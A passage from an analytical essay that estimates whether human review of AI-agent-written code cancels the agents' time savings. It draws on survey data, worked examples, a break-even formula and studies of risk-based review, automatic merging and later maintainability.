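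AI review may be more useful before a person sees the change. Of the 14 general remedies in the survey, respondents most often chose requiring authors to check their own work first, by hand or with AI. In the earlier example, each task with a 30-minute review lost 5 minutes. If the author spent five minutes checking the change first, and this raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 70%, each task would save 2 minutes. The survey measured only opinions, so the real improvement could be larger or smaller.

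### Smaller changes, review by risk and automatic merging

Nearly half of the respondents to the survey *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) said that the pull requests they had to review were too large at least half the time. The paper cites research from before AI which found that a change's size and spread affect both the reviewer's workload and how many defects the review finds.

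Smaller changes don't necessarily save time. On GitHub, doubling the lines added lowered the rate at which pull requests merged by only about 7%, according to Xu and colleagues. Each review also takes time to understand the background, however small the change. If that takes ten minutes and the reviewer then needs one minute for every ten lines, a 300-line change takes 40 minutes, while three 100-line changes take an hour. Splitting the change is worthwhile if it helps the reviewer catch more faults, or if it lets the team reject one part and keep the other two.

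A team that reviews by risk spends its time where review prevents the most harm. Like Rajasekaran's evaluator, a human review is worth doing only if it saves more than it takes. A 15-minute review might catch a serious fault in one change out of 50. If the fault takes eight hours to repair, the review saves an average of 9.6 minutes per change, so the team should skip it. If the fault corrupts customers' records and takes 40 hours to repair, the review saves an average of 48 minutes per change.

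*Who Finishes the Job?* found that the changes that later need fixing look much like the rest, which makes risk hard to judge beforehand. Reviewers also used to rely on the author's record, but several told Newman and colleagues that this no longer works when they don't know how much of the code the author has read. The damage a fault could do is easier to predict, since a payment system is more sensitive than a help page no matter who wrote the change. In the survey, 36% of respondents adjusted how much attention they gave a change according to its risk, and they ranked this about as helpful as setting aside more time.

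If a third of changes merge without human review, the same reviewing hours support 50% more merges. Spotify already merges most of its maintenance changes this way, though many are simple. The company that doubled its output began approving some changes automatically after AI review, and its overall waiting times fell. The share of changes reverted stayed stable, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show whether the right changes skipped review. A company could test this by randomly sending some of the changes eligible to skip review to a person and counting the serious faults found.

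### Why review need not cancel the gains

The break-even rule is too harsh on agents in one respect, because most companies review human code too. If reviewing a hand-written change takes h minutes, the condition becomes

s + r < a(H + h)

Human code needs review too, so only the extra time spent reviewing an agent's code counts against using the agent. If human code would take ten minutes to review, the 30-minute review that lost 5 minutes in the earlier example breaks even.

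Agents are also more likely to save time on long tasks, provided that review time grows more slowly than the time to do the work by hand. Public models now succeed about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. If reviewers accepted all the successful results, the agent would save time as long as specifying and reviewing took less than 13.5 hours. If they rejected half of them, as METR's maintainers did with older models, the limit would still be nearly seven hours. Better models raise the acceptance rate, and a good test suite can reduce how much reviewers have to check by hand.

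Code that AI helped to write isn't necessarily harder to work with later, either. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers added to a program with or without AI, and the median time was 30.7% shorter for those with AI. Other developers then extended that code without AI. Their times varied widely but didn't differ significantly between code written with AI and code written without it. The experiment measured only one later task, so it can't rule out problems that build up over years.

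The company's results are the best evidence that review need not cancel out the gains. Its engineers merged more than twice as many changes, and larger ones, with no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Reviewers already approved about half of its pull requests without comment before the target, so the company had never depended on close reading of every change. Some of the review it gave up may have been worth less than the time it took.

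Review also teaches people how the code works, and the effects of losing that may take longer to appear. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 62% said review now felt less like a chance to mentor, while 19% disagreed. If fewer people understand the code, each later review will take longer or miss more problems, so a change that saves time under the rule today could lose time in a few years.
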